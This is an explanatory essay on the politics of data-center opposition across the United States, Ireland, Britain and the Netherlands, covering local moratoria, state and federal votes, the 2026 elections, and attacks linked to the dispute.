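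Parties sometimes took positions that their labels would not suggest. In Zeewolde, a farming municipality east of Amsterdam, councillors from GroenLinks, the Green-Left party, voted for a huge data center that Meta wanted to build. DutchNews (2022) reports that Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the plan, then won 10 of the council's 19 seats, a rare majority in such a fragmented system. Meta later abandoned the site. *Dutch call a halt to new massive data centres* (DutchNews, 2022) reports that the national government had meanwhile paused other very large centers for nine months. The disputes continue, and DutchNews (2026) describes a campaign by more than 500 people against a huge center in Amsterdam that was proposed before the city imposed a moratorium.

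In Ireland, where data centers use about 22% of the country's electricity, the parties divide over them mainly along government and opposition lines. Matthews (2026), in *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland*, reports that the center-left Labour Party called in June for a moratorium on data centers and a levy to recover the costs they add to household bills. The government refused, and its energy minister compared the centers' importance to that of carmaking in Germany. In November, Paul Donnelly of Sinn Féin, the left-wing nationalist party that leads the opposition, criticized the government for lifting an earlier moratorium. A junior minister from Fine Gael, one of the two main governing parties, replied that growth would now follow a plan.

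The rhetoric in Ireland would sound familiar to Americans. Finnerty (2026) reports in *Local communities "worried" about data centres, Dáil hears* that the head of Ireland's data center lobby likened opponents to Brexit supporters and accused them of spreading conspiracy theories. Donnelly called this "reds under the bed" propaganda and "China scaremongering".

The public is closer to the opposition. In a September poll, a majority wanted data-centre construction to stop (The Irish Times, *Majority of people want data-centre construction to stop*, 2026), with the share reported as 60% (Irish Examiner, *Government at odds with public mood in regards to data centres*, 2026). An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) called it "a rift between voters and Government". The poll doesn't show agreement across parties, because the two main governing parties won just under 43% of first-preference votes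 in 2024, and nearly all of the 60% could in principle have voted for someone else.

Britain's Labour government wants data centers built quickly, and the Green Party has become their most prominent opponent. Eardley and Belli (2026), in *Greens call for temporary ban on new data centres*, report that in August, when much of the country was in drought, the party's leader, Zack Polanski, called for a freeze on approvals in England, except for small centers serving local communities. The government replied that a pause would be "a disaster for jobs and national security", though it denied offering technology companies a blank check.

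Polanski strongly blamed Labour, accusing it of putting "AI tech billionaires" ahead of communities short of water, according to Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres* (2026). In October the Greens said lobbyists had charmed the government. Barber (2026), in *Green Party accuses Labour of being ‘charmed by corporate lobbyists’*, cites a finding that 84% of ministers' meetings about data centers were with businesses or trade associations.

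But opponents in Britain don't only use the language of the left. Cottle-Hunkin's petition *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* (large battery sites), which more than 32,000 people have signed, stresses farmland, food security, heritage and foreign financing. The Scottish Greens' *Stop hyper-scale data centres in Scotland* takes a softer line than its title suggests. It accepts that data centers are essential "within limits" but warns that 24 proposed sites could together use more than 1.5 times Scotland's peak electricity demand.

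Disputes seem to take on party labels differently in systems with several parties. A voter who dislikes the government's policy can choose among several opponents, or a new local party, without joining the opposite national camp. In all three countries, the parties in power mostly defended data centers and their challengers attacked them. The same was true in Washington in 2026, so part of the American partisan gap may reflect who governs. That part could shrink or reverse if a Democratic president took office and courted the industry, as several Democratic governors once did.

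### AI as a political divide

In the United States, a party difference in concern about AI disappeared within four years. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. But the parties differed that year on regulation. With a Republican administration in office, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

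### Will the divide over data centers widen?

Alex Beauchamp, who campaigned against fracking in New York for the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, expects that the data center dispute might become partisan. He told Teirstein and Yoder that it "feels to me like the early days of the fracking fight", when many Republicans were angry too. Megan Mullin similarly warns that partisanship tends to overwhelm issues that attract national attention. Dokshin's findings strengthen their case, because party made no detectable difference to fracking bans at the start but a large one just over three years later. Data centers have been a national campaign issue for less than a year. Democrats will also control Congress from January 2027, and a vote on a national moratorium would force members to take sides in public.

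Evan Sutton, a communications consultant who connects local opponents, sees "a remarkable and probably very rare opportunity" to build alliances across party lines. Novara Media's *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* (2026) quotes Aaron Regunberg, an editor at the left-leaning *New Republic*, who argues that the movement could redirect partisan anger toward billionaires. Both are expressing hopes more than predictions. If Regunberg is right, an inflammatory frame could reduce the partisan gap.

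Some evidence supports them. In a survey that Teirstein and Yoder cite, 53% of conservative Republicans opposed local data centers, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's program on climate change communication, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. Loyalty to Trump seems to make Republicans more supportive of data centers. In an August poll that Novara Media reports, 45% of MAGA Republicans thought building them was good and 29% thought it was bad, while among other Republicans 31% thought it was good and 35% thought it was bad. Some Republican politicians are also far from Trump's position, including Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, who called for a state moratorium.

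Data centers also differ from fracking in who gets paid. A gas company leases land from many owners across a county, which gives those owners a reason to support it. A data center developer may buy land from only a few, and most other residents benefit only through taxes. Fewer neighbors therefore have a reason to defend the project and to turn to the party that supports it.

So far, the local votes on data centers look more like New York's fracking disputes in 2010 than in 2013. By the end of Dokshin's study, a town with a Republican vote one standard deviation above average was 64% less likely to ban fracking. In November 2026, places that had voted heavily for Trump restricted data centers about as readily as places that had voted for Harris. Those measures came from communities where people had already organized, so a fairer test would be to follow every town that receives a proposal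 and check whether its presidential vote begins to predict the outcome.

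## What heated politics has done to policy

Whether a New York town banned fracking came to depend on party, and whether a place accepts data centers could too. In 2026, party mattered most in state legislatures, where Democrats voted for pauses on data centers and most Republicans voted against them. A partisan divide is much harder to see in the hundreds of restrictions that towns and counties adopted, or in governors' actions.

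### Six hundred local restrictions

Miklian matched an inventory of 2,191 data center projects with a list of moratoria and other local restrictions going back to 2017. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide, had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them in 2026. The list flags 234 of the 603 for further checking, and it may omit older restrictions that had expired before the systematic search, which ran only from May to July 2026.

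More than half of the 445 counties had no data center project on record when they acted. Many councils seem to have been preparing for a proposal or copying their neighbors. Still, restrictions were more common in counties with a recorded project (27%) than in counties without a recorded project (10%).

Counties facing a project were more likely to adopt a first restriction, especially soon after the project was announced. In a typical month, about 0.1% of counties adopted their first restriction. In the first six months after an announcement, the monthly chance was 1.76 percentage points higher, which adds up to roughly ten points over the half-year. After that, the increase was less than half a point a month.

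Restrictions also appear to spread from one county to the next, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Miklian looked at counties next to a recent adopter where the same opposition group was active. There were only 54 monthly observations of such counties, and five of the counties adopted their own first restriction within three months. The estimated increase in the monthly probability of adoption was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 12.7, so it could be due to chance. The records of where each group was active are also unreliable. Language models compared 100 of these records with excerpts from their sources and found full support for the named group in seven.

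It is also unclear how many data centers the restrictions have stopped. Developers had started building 16% of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47% of other projects. But they had announced most of the first group in 2026, so they had had little time to start building. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

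The order of events is another reason for caution. Developers cancelled 24 of the projects that faced an early restriction. They cancelled ten before the local government acted, eight afterwards, and six in the same month. A project with shaky finances or no grid connection might have failed anyway.

Some restrictions didn't apply to the projects counted as facing them. Independence, Missouri, paused new applications but exempted a data center that the company Nebius was already planning there. Miklian's method still counts that project as facing a restriction because it matches projects and rules by county.

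Miklian did not test whether a county's presidential vote predicted a restriction, so the study can't show whether party explains the local decisions. Trump and Harris towns voted similarly on the November ballot questions, which suggests that party mattered little where residents decided directly.

### State votes and governors' orders

In 2026, legislators voted on statewide data center pauses in New York, according to Newsday, and in Maine, according to The Maine Monitor.

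| Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| New York Assembly, to pass a pause | 102 | 39 |
| New York Senate, to pass a pause | 44 | 16 |
| Maine House, to pass a pause | 79 | 62 |
| Maine Senate, to pass a pause | 21 | 13 |
| Maine House, to override the governor's veto | 72 | 65 |

The New York votes fell largely along party lines. Republicans argued that jobs would go to other states and that Democrats were taking control away from local governments. Building unions also tried to block the bill.

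On July 14, before the legislature's bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, paused state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. The bill would cover those above 20 megawatts. Hochul said the pause would last about a year, but according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), her order has no fixed deadline and runs until officials finish a study of the industry's effects.

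Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Hochul's Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, called a moratorium "too broad" and wanted officials to judge each application separately. Yet the Long Island town of Brookhaven, which has a Republican supervisor, was likely to pass its own 18-month moratorium. Blakeman's position would allow that, because he objected to a statewide rule and thought communities that wanted a data center should be free to have one.

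In April 2026, Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a Democratic bill that would have stopped permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Almost every Democratic legislator supported the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a data center planned for a closed mill in Jay, where local officials wanted the project. She agreed that a moratorium was otherwise appropriate, Industrial Info Resources reports.

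The attempt to override the veto needed 92 of the 137 votes cast in the House and fell 20 short. Most Democrats voted to override and most Republicans to sustain, though The Maine Wire (2026) notes that a few members of each party crossed over. Party explains most of the individual votes, but the governor vetoed the bill because of one town's hopes for its old mill.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, promised in a June 10 letter to regulators to work for laws that would make data centers pay for their own electrical infrastructure, use water-efficient cooling and report their electricity and water use every year (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). He also promised to repeal their sales tax exemption.

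The letter had little immediate effect on the rules, according to E&E News' *Texas governor talks tough on data centers, calls for clampdown*. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, already required regulators to rewrite many of them, and the legislature was not due to meet until January 2027. Abbott went further on August 3, when he ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and said that none could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

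Some Texas Republicans wanted more than Abbott had offered in June. KTBB (2026) reports that at the party's state convention, a county chairman whose county faced eight proposals asked for a special legislative session, and a state representative suggested giving counties more authority. Texas acted through its governor and regulators, so no vote shows whether the parties in its legislature would divide. Abbott then lost the November election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who will decide whether to keep the promises he made for the 2027 session.

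Governors of both parties have also turned against tax breaks. Hochul said she would seek to end New York's sales tax exemptions in 2027. Illinois's Democratic governor, J.B. Pritzker, told his officials to stop processing new tax-incentive agreements from July 1, according to Particle.news' *New York and Illinois Move to Pause New Large Data Centers*. Ending a tax break is politically easier than blocking data centers, because it doesn't forbid any town from building one.

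### What Congress and the president have done

Washington has argued about two different questions: whether states may regulate AI, and whether companies may keep building data centers.

President Trump and his allies have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for it, but the bill also covered taxes and health care, so the vote is weak evidence of how members viewed the AI provision. In July the Senate voted separately on that provision and removed it, 99 to 1. Many Republican senators were defending their own states' laws, including protections for children and musicians.

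Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave most state rules on data center infrastructure alone. A governor such as Ron DeSantis could therefore fight Trump over AI regulation without fighting over any particular data center. The White House followed with recommendations to Congress in March 2026.

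Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centers until Congress adopted wider protections against harm from AI. The bill had no realistic chance of passing because Republicans control both chambers until January 2027. Members' statements suggest it would have split Democrats from each other as well as from Republicans, since Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman both attacked it. A milder bill on electricity costs would probably attract more Republicans than a national halt, because Abbott's proposals closely resemble Democratic ones.

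### Did opposing data centers win elections?

Many of November's winners had campaigned against data centers. Hinojosa had called for a moratorium in Texas until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there for the Democrats, wanted to end the tax exemption. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine had called for pauses. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities, for the first time since 1996.

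These results show that candidates who attack data centers can win, but not that the attacks are why they won. In Texas, Democrats took offices that have little to do with data centers, including agriculture commissioner, which they had not held for 40 years. A broad swing toward Democrats would produce the same pattern regardless of what voters thought of data centers. Abbott had also promised to repeal the tax exemption that Talarico attacked, so if data centers decided the governor's race, voters must have cared about the remaining difference between the candidates or distrusted Abbott's change of position.

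The Ohio Senate race looks more promising as evidence, because Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his case against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and won. On the same ballot, Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Build American AI, the industry-backed group, spent heavily in the state.

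But an Ohioan could vote for a charter amendment and for Husted. The amendments gave people a way to stop data centers without changing parties, which may have made the Senate race matter less to them. Brown was also running in a good year for Democrats, with voters worried about prices.

Comparing Brown's results with his narrow defeat in Ohio's 2024 Senate race is one way to separate these effects. If his share of the vote rose by five points in places with a proposed data center and by four in otherwise similar places, the proposals would account for about one point. This comparison would miss voters who objected to data centers elsewhere in the state, but it would be better evidence than a win alone or the claim in the Republican memo that his attacks were working.

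There are some signs that voters had the subject in mind. Jamil Davis, an organizer with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people brought up utility bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on doors (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). But many Americans still did not know their House candidate's position on the subject shortly before the election.

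Politicians are already acting as though the issue wins votes. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 Democrats who might run for president. Between January and mid-October, their mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled, and data centers were among the most common subjects in their press releases. The research was for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology companies. Even if these Democrats have misjudged what wins votes, they could make the issue more partisan before that becomes clear.

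### Does loud conflict crowd out workable rules?

One worry is that hostile publicity favors demands short enough for a yard sign, such as "Ban data centers," over changes to the rules that determine who pays for them. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines and substations for one campus, expecting to recover the money in equal payments over 20 years. If the company leaves after five, $450 million is still unpaid, before interest. Other customers may have to cover it unless the company signed a contract to keep paying. A one-year moratorium does not put such a contract in place.

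On this argument, legislators will spend their limited time fighting over a ban and neglect rules on electricity rates, water disclosure and where companies can build data centers. The hostility could then spread to other AI laws, as legislators come to see any regulation as a win for the other side.

New York's legislature passed a data center moratorium in a bill that also requires environmental impact assessments and new rate classes for electricity and water, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill also requires data centers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources. The demand for a pause did not keep these technical rules out of the bill, and it probably helped them pass.

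Later events further support the argument, because the simplest measure came first. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that Hochul put a pause into effect in July, but the bill containing the detailed rules was still on its way to her in early December. However, Hochul intended the pause to give regulators time to finish separate rules on how data centers must supply their own power, so the delay may still produce the kind of regulation that critics of heated politics want.

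The outcome was less favorable in Maine, where Governor Mills vetoed a bill that included a data center moratorium. The bill would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go and report by February 2027 (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026). Because legislators had tied this modest step to the moratorium, the veto stopped both. But Mills objected to a missing exemption, not to the tone of the debate, and a governor can appoint a study group without a new law.

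In Texas, at the height of the campaign, Abbott mostly proposed technical rules on who pays for power lines, how data centers cool their computers and what they must report. Public anger seems to have pushed him toward detailed rules. But lawmakers did not need a public fight to start regulating, since they had passed Senate Bill 6 a year earlier, when far fewer people were paying attention.

It is harder to tell whether the heated politics over data centers has affected wider AI regulation. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 shows that the parties could agree about state AI laws before data centers became a national campaign issue. More proposals have followed, including bills listed by Mills and Curi on disclosure by AI developers and on "kill switches" for AI models. Rishi Bharwani of Reset Tech told them that AI regulation had gone from a low priority to a top issue in six months. The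 proposals don't show whether Republicans will vote for measures that Democrats are campaigning on, but no vote comparable to the one in 2025 shows that Republicans have become less willing.

### Or does it give residents power?

Research by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper suggests that public attention to an issue can usefully limit business's influence over policy. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examined how European countries and Japan set the rules for corporate takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the public wasn't watching, because politicians had little to gain from learning a dull subject and deferred to the managers' expertise. When an issue became prominent, managers lost some of this advantage because voters might punish a politician for siding with business.

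Data center deals often start the way Culpepper describes. Developers approach officials in private to negotiate over land, power and tax breaks, and residents may hear about a project only after most of the terms are set.

Publicity helped bring about a data center pause in Waterloo, Iowa. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Waterloo residents, who had learned that their own city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, pressed for a pause too. The city council adopted one seven weeks after the radio report. Miklian's account doesn't establish that councillors were copying Linn County, but they probably wouldn't have acted then without pressure from residents.

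In March 2026, after residents and environmental groups asked for a pause on new data centers, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, unanimously approved one of 180 days. The pause gave campaigners time to influence future projects, but it covered only new applications. The two projects that had provoked the campaign, including one by Nebius, were already seeking permits and could continue under the old rules.

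Miklian's national figures also suggest that more publicity or protest doesn't necessarily give opponents more power. Local governments were about equally likely to restrict data centers soon after an announcement whether or not journalists had covered the project by then: 11 of 82 counties with coverage did so, and 10 of 82 without it. Developers had started building only one of 39 projects where an early restriction came before any recorded opposition, compared with 17 of 71 where opposition came first. The gap was still 18.8 percentage points after adjustments for timing and size.

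That doesn't mean protest helps developers. A permit application gives residents something specific to fight, but it may also exempt the project from a new moratorium. Protest would then be most common around the projects that are hardest to stop. Some opposition will also have gone unrecorded, particularly in places with few journalists.

Culpepper's argument is about attention, which doesn't have to be hostile or partisan. The most useful news report for a resident may be one that gives the date of a hearing. Miklian found 15 counties where journalists had published the date, typically with 12 days' notice, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. Residents in Waterloo needed to know about the one-dollar land offer before the council was committed to it.

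### Threats and violence

In the early hours of April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center in his district. Nobody was hurt. A note left there read "No Data Centers". The note links the shooting to the dispute more directly than anything known about the other attacks that month, but it doesn't show what its writer had read or which party, if any, they supported.

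Four days later, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn down the building. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves electricity bills, water or a particular data center.

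On April 12, police arrested two people over a gunshot from a car near Altman's home. The arrests alone don't show that the suspects were aiming at Altman or had any opinion about AI, so it would be a mistake to count the shooting as a second attack by AI's opponents.

The man accused of the firebombing had written online about the danger of extinction and had joined a discussion forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. The group condemned the attack and said that his messages there had not explicitly called for violence. His posts are good evidence of what he believed but much weaker evidence that online argument made him act, because many people read and write the same warnings without attacking anyone.

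Altman initially linked the attack to a critical magazine article about him, writing that he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He later said he regretted calling the article incendiary. The allegations concern fear of AI itself, and nothing in them suggests that the article prompted the attack or that the suspect saw Altman as a member of an opposing party.
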